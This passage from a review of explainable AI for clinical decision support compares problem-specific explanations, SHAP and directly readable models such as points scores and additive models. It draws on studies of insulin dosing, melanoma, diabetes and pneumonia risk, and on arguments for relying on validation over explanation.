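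Jia and colleagues consider software that predicts whether an intensive care patient is ready for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube. Removing the tube too early or too late can cause harm, and published rates of reinsertion range from 3% to more than 30%. Their neural network uses 25 inputs, which DeepLIFT, a generic explanation method, can rank by their contribution to a prediction. But clinicians are more likely to ask whether the patient's acid-base balance, oxygenation and circulation are good enough. Jia and colleagues therefore sorted the inputs into six clinical groups and suggested adding up the contributions within each group.

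Adding scores together can hide a conflict between measurements. If carbon dioxide counts 0.3 against extubation and blood acidity counts 0.3 in favour, acid-base balance scores zero, as it would if neither had mattered. Jia and colleagues also plan a version that first converts the measurements into clinical concepts and then predicts from those, so the concepts would be part of the calculation instead of a summary added later.

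The same example shows why a counterfactual explanation needs medical knowledge. For one patient who was not ready, the software found nine changes that would have reversed the prediction, including lowering the oxygen supply from 100% to 40% and halving one ventilator pressure. Staff choose these settings according to how much support the patient needs, so turning them down would not make her ready. A generic program can be told to keep age fixed, but someone with clinical knowledge has to tell it which inputs are treatments.

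Clinicians notice such gaps. Those interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study in cardiovascular care, mostly liked SHAP charts but wanted normal ranges and a better view of changes over time. How much explanation clinicians need also depends on the decision. A nurse who spoke to Rahman and colleagues expected to need less explanation for bed planning than for a suspected pneumonia that might be another lung disease.

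A doctor who receives raw attributions has to translate them into clinical terms at the bedside, perhaps in a hurry, and a colleague may translate them differently. If developers do the translation in advance, specialists can check it before anyone relies on it. This is the best argument for problem-specific methods, and it is strongest where decisions are urgent.

### Finding out what to explain

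Jia and colleagues begin the design process by establishing who will use the software, for what task and in what setting. They then set four requirements: relevant information at the right time, several types of explanation, several levels of detail, and a way for users to ask for more. They consider an explanation successful if it helps clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, so that clinician and software together do better than either alone. As of 2023, they had planned experiments to test this but had not run them.

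Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, took a similar process as far as mock-up screens. They searched the medical literature for information that could explain a diagnosis and found 20 items. They then asked six Dutch paediatricians to rate each item for a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Finally, they designed 12 screens, which the same paediatricians rated.

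The paediatricians wanted the software to show evidence against its diagnosis as well as for it, though not all of them considered contrary evidence important when explaining their own diagnoses. They also wanted to know the alternative diagnoses, the software's certainty, what would increase it, and how well the software had performed in similar cases. SHAP can supply evidence for and against an output, but not a record of performance in similar cases.

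The designers first showed certainty as a probability, but found that users could mistake 50% for a random guess, or assume that any figure below 50% meant another diagnosis was more likely. They replaced the number with a five-point scale in words. Such a scale may work for choosing between several diagnoses, but it would work poorly for a risk estimate, because a doctor cannot compare "fairly certain" with a 30% threshold for intensive care.

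Asking clinicians what they want is a limited design method. The paediatricians rated almost everything as important, which gives a designer little help in deciding what to leave out. They were also judging mock-ups, and two of them each found one screen hard to understand.

*Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* used interviews, prototype feedback and usability testing in a more urgent setting, with perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. The resulting guidelines call for decision trees with layers of detail, and for information that perfusionists can consult during the operation and review afterwards. This keeps the urgent part of an explanation short and the rest available.

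### Guidelines and population risks in diabetes

Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, built a system that adds context to SHAP. It serves doctors, especially less experienced ones in primary care, whose patients have just received a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. It works in these steps:

1. A neural network estimates the patient's risk of chronic kidney disease within a year from age group, sex and past diagnoses.
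2. SHAP identifies the diagnoses that contributed most.
3. The software turns these into questions, such as what to do about high blood pressure.
4. A language model searches 2,379 sentences from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines for answers.
5. A dashboard shows the answers with the risk estimate, the SHAP values and the average risk in comparison groups, such as patients on Medicare.

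One example screen shows a risk of 66.35%, with high blood pressure among the contributing factors. The guideline passage beside it advises doctors to set individual targets for blood pressure and blood sugar. This advice is useful for planning treatment, but it doesn't support the risk estimate, since the same passage could appear for a patient with a 20% risk. The dashboard can also show the patient's A1C, a measure of average blood sugar. A doctor could easily assume that a high A1C had raised the estimate, but the network uses no laboratory results.

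The search was unreliable for diseases. On 71 questions about them, even the best version's first answer was relevant only about 47% of the time. On drugs, the best version's first answer was relevant about 95% of the time, but there were only six questions. One of the researchers marked the correct answers, and a clinical colleague checked some of them.

Four clinicians then tried the dashboard, each with three patients. All of them saw value in linking the kidney risk to guidelines and to the patient's other conditions. They also asked about things the SHAP values left unexplained, such as how a skull fracture could increase the risk of kidney disease. They wanted to know which factors they could change and whether any proposed drug was unsafe for the patient. The study shows that clinicians want this context, but not that it improves care, because nobody compared their decisions with and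 without it.

### Medical rules in an insulin explanation

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and uses medical knowledge to calculate its explanations. A neural network predicts the dose, and a separate procedure attributes that dose to single inputs and to pairs of inputs. For the invented model from earlier sections, this method would report 1.2 for lactate, 0.8 for breathing and 0.6 for the two together, whereas SHAP splits the 0.6 between them.

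Like SHAP's general version, the procedure fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for altered copies of the patient. He and colleagues add a penalty to the fit, so that it looks for the attributions that minimise

misfit to the network + λ × violation of medical rules

Three specialists reviewed the explanations in repeated rounds, and engineers turned the specialists' corrections into five kinds of rules. One rule discourages explanations that count a rise in blood glucose as a reason to give less insulin. Another limits the weight of missing records. The number λ sets how strictly the rules apply.

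In one example, a patient's pre-lunch dose had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his post-lunch glucose had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason to lower the next dose. With the rules in place, it counted as a reason to raise the dose, which makes medical sense.

Three endocrinologists compared the two versions in 40 cases without knowing which was which. The share of items they judged correct in content, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but they still judged about a quarter of the items wrong in some respect.

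He and colleagues also tested the effect on decisions. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients under three conditions: without AI, with the AI's recommended dose, and with that dose and its explanation. The researchers measured the difference between each chosen dose and one set by an expert panel. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the dose alone and 0.89 with the explanation. The error with the explanation was statistically significantly lower than without AI, but not than with the dose alone.

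Every clinician saw the same patients under each condition in the same order, at least a week apart, with the explanation last, so practice may account for some of the gain. Average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of 10. Senior clinicians became more confident without becoming much more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that explanations may be indispensable in some situations, but these results are too weak to support that.

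In a further test on ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but replaced the explanation with a scrambled one that made no medical sense. The benefit, measured by a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially among junior clinicians. The clinicians evidently paid attention to the content of the explanations. The study did not test the more dangerous combination of a wrong dose and a sensible explanation.

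### Melanoma in dermatologists' terms

Clinical concepts are easier to use with images than with tables of measurements. Jia and colleagues describe two ways to use them. Developers can build a network that first identifies the concepts and then bases its prediction on them, or they can search a trained network for signs that it has learned them. The second approach fails if the network never learned the concepts that clinicians use.

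Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, presented a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. It works on images taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. Its type of explanation can name the evidence for a diagnosis, such as an irregular network of pigment, while a heat map can show only where the evidence is. The dermatologist can then look for the named feature herself. Such explanations are less common than image-based ones. Of the 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer reviewed in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, 17 used image-based explanations and eight used dermatologists' concepts.

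*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reported that the system increased trust and confidence among 116 clinicians, but neither measure shows whether their diagnoses improved. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested diagnostic accuracy with 76 dermatologists and 16 images. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with an AI that gave none. This difference amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist, but it is a statistically significant gain from the explanation itself, and the insulin study did not find one.

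Eye tracking in the follow-up study suggested that dermatologists made more mental effort when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex. A specialist studying a photograph can make that effort more easily than a team treating a patient in shock.

### Adding a clinical explanation to SHAP

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) more directly isolates the effect of adding clinical context. Clinicians received a recommendation alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants, so practice should not have favoured any of them.

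The main measure was the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from an initial decision to the recommendation that a person moves. If a doctor first chooses a dose of 2, sees a recommendation of 4 and settles on 3, the weight is 0.5. The clinical explanation produced the highest average weight in every seniority group.

| Clinicians | Recommendation only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
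|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (junior doctors) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences were not statistically significant among fellows or surgeons. Emergency doctors responded most strongly, with averages of 0.43, 0.69 and 0.83. Trust and satisfaction also increased at each step, and the average usability score rose from 60 out of 100 to 69 and then 73. Participants did not find the version with the most information any more complex.

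These results show that clinical explanations persuade clinicians, which is good only if the recommendation is correct. The weight of advice measures how far doctors move towards a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, so a weight of 0.83 could be a benefit or a hazard in a setting prone to automation bias.

The clinical content may also be only part of the cause. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments with members of the public and medical students, who at first seemed to prefer a simpler attribution method to SHAP. Once the researchers took format into account, most of that preference was for text over charts. A clinical explanation written in sentences may have the same advantage. An experiment could separate the effects of content and format by adding a condition that puts the SHAP values into plain words without medical context.

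### An explanation for the patient at 40%

For the patient with high lactate and fast breathing, a system built for one hospital's wards might show the following. The model and figures are invented.

| Text on the screen | Role |
|---|---|
| The model uses two findings: high lactate (4.1 at 14:10) and fast breathing (28 a minute at 14:30). | Describes the model |
| With normal lactate and the same breathing, it would estimate 10%. | Describes the model |
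| Lactate has doubled since 08:00. The model does not use this. | Supports the conclusion |
| Of 250 earlier patients on these wards with both findings, 96 (38%) deteriorated within 24 hours under usual care. | Supports the conclusion |
| Nobody has recorded urine output since 09:00. The model does not use it. | Warns of missing evidence |
| The ward's protocol for high lactate is to repeat the test within two hours and call a senior doctor. | Suggests the next step |

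Only the first two lines describe the calculation. A generic method could produce most of their content, although someone still has to define "high" and "fast". The rest depends on knowing which trends matter, what a doctor would check next, and how this hospital responds. The missing urine measurement is an example, because low output can mean the kidneys aren't getting enough blood, and a nurse can check it quickly.

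The record of earlier patients is the strongest evidence for the estimate. If 96 of 250 deteriorated, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 45%, which includes the model's 40%. If the mistyped interaction term described earlier made the screen show 83%, the record would still show 38%, and the doctor would have a reason to doubt the model. The rising lactate and the protocol would look just as convincing beside 83% as beside 40%. Developers could test an explanation by inserting a wrong estimate and checking which parts still appear to support it.

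If a model had many inputs, few patients would match on all of them, so specialists would have to decide which features make patients comparable. The screen should show those features.

The real screen should also show the labels in the right-hand column in some form. Without them, a doctor may assume the model has already counted the rising lactate and fail to adjust the estimate for it.

### Cost, transfer and small studies

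Designing explanations for one clinical problem takes work that a hospital cannot directly reuse for another. Chari and colleagues needed 654 marked guideline answers to evaluate explanations for one complication of diabetes, and He and colleagues needed repeated reviews by three specialists for one drug. A hospital with separate models for sepsis, cardiac arrest and readmission would have to do similar work for each, whereas it could apply SHAP to all of them with little extra design.

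Supporters can reply that some of the work carries over to other clinical problems. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues documented their screen designs as reusable patterns, and a layout that shows evidence for and against ADHD could do the same for sepsis. Hospitals could also limit the effort to decisions where a mistake could be fatal.

Transfer between hospitals is a harder problem. One of He and colleagues' rules is designed to make the explanation use the glucose readings most relevant to each dose. It raised the share of such readings from 30.9% to 65.4% in data from the original hospital, but only from 26.0% to 43.5% in data from two others, although all three are in Shanghai. Specialists' ratings improved in both sets of data. Medical knowledge changes too, and a system that quotes the 2021 diabetes guidelines will eventually give outdated advice.

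However, a hospital should check a model's calibration on its own patients anyway, and the same data would supply the outcomes of comparable patients for the explanation.

The evaluations are mostly small. Four clinicians judged the diabetes dashboard, six judged the ADHD screens and eight judged the insulin system. Groups of that size can reveal a confusing screen but cannot show that a system prevents rare, serious errors. The melanoma studies are larger, but they concern single images rather than patients whose condition is changing.

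### When the explanation is more sensible than the model

The most serious objection is that medical knowledge can make an explanation plausible at the expense of faithfulness. He and colleagues' rules changed the explanation but not the network that recommends the dose. Suppose the network had a fault and lowered the dose by 1 unit when glucose rose. An ordinary fit would report an effect of −1, and a specialist would see the mistake. Suppose a rule adds a penalty of nine times the square of any negative effect. The procedure then looks for the number a that minimises

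(a + 1)² + 9a²

The answer is a = −0.1. The explanation would show the fault at a tenth of its real size, but the patient would still receive 1 unit too little. A stricter rule would make the fault look even smaller.

The real system does not necessarily conceal such faults. Some of the original explanations may have been wrong about the network, since sampling and correlated inputs can produce errors, and the medical rules may have corrected them. But He and colleagues report agreement with specialists and not how much the rules worsened the explanations' fit to the network, so readers cannot tell whether the rules corrected the explanations or hid faults in the network.

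Clinicians rely on the explanation to help them find out whether a dose is correct. If the rules make every explanation sound reasonable, clinicians lose one of the signs that something is wrong. One defence of such explanations is that clinicians need a sound reason for the dose, not an accurate account of a neural network, since a pharmacist could justify a correct dose without knowing how the software calculated it. This defence works when the dose is correct, but it doesn't help clinicians recognise an incorrect one.

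Developers could reduce the danger by calculating the explanation both with and without the rules. A large difference would mean that either the explanation method or the model had conflicted with accepted medicine for this patient, and the software could warn the clinician instead of hiding the difference. Developers could also apply the rules to the model itself, so that higher glucose could not make it lower the insulin dose. A faithful explanation would then obey the rule without correction.

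## The case for models that can be read directly

When developers build medical rules into the model itself, specialists can check the calculation that produces the estimate instead of relying on a separate explanation that may misdescribe it. Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that if a post hoc explanation always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and the hospital could use it instead. If it matches for only, say, 90% of patients, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and the user can't tell which patients those are.

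This argument is stronger against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model than against partial ones. The statement "With normal lactate, the model would estimate 10%" is exactly true of the invented model, though it describes only part of it. Rudin objects that partial explanations can leave out too much to be useful. In her example, a heat map showing why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky looks almost the same as one showing why it might contain a flute.

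She also argues that large models are more prone to data-entry errors. If staff enter 1% of values wrongly, about 76% of calculations with 142 inputs will contain at least one error, compared with 14% of calculations with 15 inputs. This matters less when software takes the values directly from the record.

### Points, curves and rules

A points score gives each finding a whole number of points and converts the total into a risk. Hospitals already use such scores. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision support and the prediction of adverse events* cites early warning scores, which add up points for a few chosen measurements. The invented model can also be written as a points score, with 6 points for high lactate, 4 for fast breathing and 3 more for having both. Dividing the total by 5 and subtracting 3 gives the log-odds, so a patient with both findings scores 13 points and has a risk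 of 40.1%, as before.

Smaller numbers are easier to add but less exact. With 2 points for lactate, 1 for breathing and 1 for both, the same patient's risk would be about 35%. Newer algorithms therefore search for good whole numbers directly instead of rounding a finished formula. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped develop, looks for the points that minimise

misfit to the data + λ × number of findings with points

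A larger λ produces a shorter score. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, including Rudin, 2023) presents a related method, GroupFasterRisk. One of its scores uses 15 inputs from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to estimate the risk of dying in hospital. Being over 80 adds 13 points and being on a ventilator adds 9. A total of 63 points means a 39.4% risk.

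GroupFasterRisk can also force risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. Without this constraint, it gave patients in the deepest coma a lower risk than patients in a slightly lighter one, which matched the data but not medical knowledge. The constraint raised the AUROC of a ten-input score at other hospitals from 0.840 to 0.844.

A generalised additive model replaces points with curves. It has one curve for each input, reads off the value for the patient and adds the values up:

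log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(breathing rate) + …

Unlike a simple regression, a generalized additive model can show that risk stays flat over one range and climbs over another. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of death from pneumonia in which the age curve is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. On that curve alone, an 86-year-old has nearly twice the odds of death of a 40-year-old. This type of model can also include terms for pairs of inputs, like the 0.6LR in the invented model, and a coloured grid can display each pair.

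A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. For a ward that moves patients to intensive care at 30% risk, the invented model reduces to a single rule: if lactate is high and breathing is fast, move the patient; otherwise, do not. The rule is easy to remember but does not distinguish patients at 14% risk from those at 5%. The CORELS algorithm finds the list that minimizes its error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

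### From two inputs to fifty

The earlier table of four risks shows the invented model completely. A table for ten yes-or-no inputs would need 1,024 rows, and one for fifty would be too long to print. A person can still read a fifty-input additive model one curve at a time. But Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, and fifty inputs also form 1,225 possible pairs.

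Developers can keep the model small. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved little beyond 30 inputs. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs and uses only ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, so a specialist could study all 56 terms in an afternoon.

Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. One patient, with a 93% risk, had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. Such a list is faithful because its numbers are the ones the model adds up, but it omits thousands of terms. The doctor sees something much like a SHAP chart, and the model is readable only in the sense that a person could look up any part of it.

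### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which rated patients with asthma as low risk, came from a large American project in the mid-1990s that studied which patients could safely be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs.

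The researchers also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real because these patients had usually received intensive care and it had worked. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowered risk. The researchers knew ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma input or retraining the networks without patients who had asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care and therefore appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change the weight by hand.

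Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody noticed because the rule-based method had no rule about it. A short readable model can therefore miss problems in the data that a more detailed readable model reveals.

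The additive model's heart rate curve also exposed a gap in the records. The curve had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated those rates as normal, and the database stored them as zero.

Developers can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20% in pneumonia records from 1989. For a patient whose other findings give an 11% risk, the term would lower the estimate to 9%. Deleting it restores 11%, and reversing its sign gives about 13%. The records do not show how many of these patients would have died at home, so someone has to choose between the figures on medical grounds.

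Ordinary testing also favours the unrepaired model. Caruana (2022) points out in slides that a model scores better on test data if it predicts that asthma lowers risk, because the asthma patients in the test data received the same intensive treatment as those in the training data. The unrepaired model would suit an insurer forecasting deaths under usual care, but not a doctor deciding whom to admit.

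Treatment can also distort the curves for laboratory results. In intensive care records that Lengerich and colleagues studied, the risk of death peaked at a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL and then fell, although higher creatinine means worse kidney function. Doctors used continuous dialysis more often at the higher levels. A constraint that stops the curve from falling would at best flatten it. The sickest patients would no longer look safer than moderately ill ones, but the model would still understate the risk they would face without dialysis.

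### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age and blood results. Studies on such data usually compare readable models with random forests or boosted trees such as XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and are too large to read. A paper with "interpretable" in its title may not use a readable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, for example, uses boosted trees explained with SHAP.

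Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on pneumonia and readmission. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) and *Prediction of in-hospital mortality risk in cardiac arrest patients using machine learning* both compared XGBoost with logistic regression using intensive care databases.

| Outcome and data | Readable models (AUC) | Opaque models (AUC) |
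|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia, 14,199 patients | Additive with pairs 0.858, logistic regression 0.843 | LogitBoost 0.849, random forest 0.846 |
| Readmission within 30 days, 296,724 patients | Additive with pairs 0.783, logistic regression 0.752 | LogitBoost 0.784, random forest 0.767 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission, 2,353 stays | Logistic regression 0.823 | XGBoost 0.855 |
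| Death in hospital after cardiac arrest | Logistic regression 0.783 | XGBoost 0.828 |

The additive models matched or beat the opaque ones, while plain logistic regression often fell behind. In the cardiac arrest study, XGBoost ranked four or five more pairs of patients correctly out of every 100 than logistic regression did. That is a real loss for a hospital that chooses logistic regression, but the study does not show how an additive model would have done. The results of the 2026 comparison on 2,353 stays are less certain, because only 191 patients died and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Logistic regression was also slightly ahead in that comparison on a measure that gives more weight to how many of the flagged patients die.

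Points scores lose a little more accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on one hospital's records and tested them on a database from many US hospitals. Their 15-input score reached an AUROC of 0.859 and their 40-input score 0.864, compared with 0.873 for APACHE IVa, an established score with 142 inputs. On the original hospital's data, random forests were the most accurate, but they had about a million adjustable numbers, compared with at most 82 in the points scores. The 15-input score predicted close to the actual number of deaths in the test database, while APACHE IVa predicted about a quarter too many. That comparison was uneven, because Zhu and colleagues had first recalibrated their scores on 2,000 patients from the same database.

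*Survival Modeling Using Deep Learning, Machine Learning, and Statistical Methods* compared predictions of death after hospital admission and also found no significant difference in discrimination between statistical methods and more complex ones.

Readable models may have an advantage when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, predicted death, length of stay and readmission in intensive care using records from Dresden and from MIMIC-IV, an American database. Simpler models, including additive ones, kept their accuracy significantly better when moved between the two datasets and needed less local training data. Complex models did best only when a hospital had a large dataset of its own.

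Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. Rudin theorizes that accurate readable models are common because, if there are enough of these models, at least one is probably readable. *FasterRisk* (2022), which describes the predecessor of GroupFasterRisk, reports that the method produces a collection of good points scores within minutes for experts to choose from. But two equally accurate scores can give the same patient different points for the same finding, so the reasons a doctor reads depend partly on which score the hospital picked.

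Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models when an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are. None of the American, European or British rules described earlier includes either requirement. The weaker one seems reasonable for risk estimates based on tables of measurements, since training GroupFasterRisk on the records of 30,238 patients took at most two hours on a laptop.

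### Images, waveforms and free text

The evidence that readable models lose little accuracy comes from tables in which each column already has a clinical meaning. Sometimes that is because a person has already interpreted the raw data. The pneumonia data, for example, include chest X-ray findings such as a collapsed lung, which somebody recorded after reading the X-ray. A model that starts from the image has to find the collapse itself, and a points score for individual pixels would be meaningless, as would one for single samples from a heart tracing or single letters in a clinical note.

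Rudin accepts that images need a different kind of readability. She describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities, such as by comparing a sparrow's head and throat with typical examples. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The comparison is part of the calculation, so the explanation is more faithful than a heat map drawn afterwards. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and a radiologist who saw a shadow matched to an earlier pneumonia could not check whether the network matched them because of the disease or because of the X-ray machine.

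Developers can instead turn a heart tracing into named measurements, such as the heart rate and the width of each beat, and feed them into an additive model. Doctors can read this last step, but the model cannot use anything in the tracing that the measurements do not capture.

### Weights that mislead a careful reader

A weight in a readable model depends on which other inputs the model contains. If developers removed breathing from the invented model and retrained it, part of breathing's weight would shift to the correlated lactate input. Lactate would then look more dangerous, although the patients had not changed. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models as statements about causes, when the models describe only correlations.

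The same problem makes the model harder to repair. If developers remove asthma and retrain the model, inputs that accompany asthma, such as wheezing, may start to lower the predicted risk instead. Editing the finished model avoids this shift, but it doesn't remove any part of the pattern that the model has already learned from wheezing.

People do not always correct a visible oddity in a model. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* notes that the Elixhauser score, which summarises a patient's other illnesses, gives negative weights to obesity and AIDS. Taken literally, these weights mean that AIDS lowers the risk of death. The likely cause is some difference between patients that the score does not measure.

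### Whether readers catch the errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight, and half of each group could see the formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation could affect the results.

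Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than those who saw the eight-input model without its formula. The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

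The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better in the third experiment, in which everyone gave their own estimates before seeing the model.

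A doctor knows far more about patients than these participants knew about apartments, so the result may not carry over to a hospital. It is still consistent with the pneumonia case. The people who found the asthma error were looking for faults in the whole model before anyone used it, and they knew that asthma is dangerous. The participants in the apartment study saw one case at a time and were trying to get the price right, which is closer to the position of a doctor with a patient at 40%. Readability is therefore likely to help most when specialists review every term in advance. At the bedside, software could flag unusual patients or prompt doctors to enter their own estimate first. Both measures work without a readable model, but entering an estimate takes time that a team answering an alarm may not have.

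## The case for relying on validation instead of explanation

The pneumonia researchers found the asthma error by reading a rule. Others argue that hospitals should rely on validation rather than explanation. Validation means evidence that a model performs well for patients whose records weren't used to train it and, ideally, that patients do better when clinicians use it. On this view, describing the model's calculation adds little to that evidence and may do harm.

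Many ethicists also oppose requiring explainability in every case. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers that took a position on whether medical decision support must be explainable. Of these, 27 argued against a general requirement and 17 argued for one. Three of the 17 would accept only models that people can read directly, as Rudin proposes. The question remains unsettled, and a count of papers can't determine which side is right. The review also left out empirical studies.

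### London's argument from medical practice

Freyer and colleagues credit the philosopher Alex John London with a major argument against requiring explainability, which he published in 2019. London starts with treatments that doctors used before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

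Treatments that came with an explanation have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when causal knowledge is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, a tested result deserves more trust than a plausible explanation of why it should occur.

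London then compares software with clinicians. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient often can't say exactly what she is responding to, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. He argues that demanding reasons only from software would therefore be a double standard. He also calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because choosing a less accurate model means missing more patients, some of whom could die.

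London would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with existing care in prospective trials, and reassess it as clinical practice changes.

The drug examples show that people can reasonably trust something without knowing its mechanism. But many requests for explanation are only about what went into a calculation. For example, a nurse may want to know whether a risk estimate depends on a slipped oxygen sensor, without asking why low oxygen is dangerous. Similarly, a pharmacist can say exactly what is in a lithium tablet, although nobody fully understands how lithium works.

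The double-standard argument is weaker. A doctor's stated reasons may be rationalisations, as London points out, but a colleague can ask her whether she knew about the seizure, and she can change her mind. London's point about accuracy matters only where a readable model is less accurate, and on tables of measurements the best readable models lose little accuracy. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against the charge of lethal prejudice. According to Freyer and colleagues, Hatherley et al. share the critics' doubts about post hoc methods but conclude that hospitals should use only readable models.

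London also reads the asthma case differently. In his view, the model was right about usual care, and using it for an untested decision, such as whom to send home, would be the mistake. But ordinary validation would have missed that mistake, because the unrepaired model scores better on the usual test data. A trial that sent home patients it rated low-risk could have revealed the mistake, but would have endangered patients with asthma, whereas reading the rule endangered no one.

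### How far software resembles a drug

A drug trial usually remains informative for longer, and in more places, than a test of a risk model. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on which tests the staff order, how soon the laboratory reports the results and how nurses record breathing. Patients' responses to a drug also vary, but human biology changes much more slowly than hospital routines.

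Validation also tends to be weaker for software than for drugs. A drug trial measures whether patients who take the drug do better, while most model validations measure only whether the predictions match what happened, which is closer to checking the accuracy of a laboratory test. London asks for trials that measure whether using a model helps patients, but few models have had one.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need some knowledge of a complex device to control the ways it can fail. They add that accepting unexplained treatments today does not make ignorance desirable. Their argument supports training users in how a system works and where it fails, but it does not show that users need reasons for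 each output.

### Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's argument

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued more narrowly that current explanation methods cannot justify an individual prediction and can create false confidence. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but can't help them decide about one patient, because users often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

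The argument depends partly on how faithful the explanations are, and the tests described earlier gave mixed results. The argument also assumes that clinicians cannot judge an explanation. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. In health records each input has a clear meaning, so a clinician who learns that body mass index and glucose drove an estimate may be able to judge whether it makes sense.

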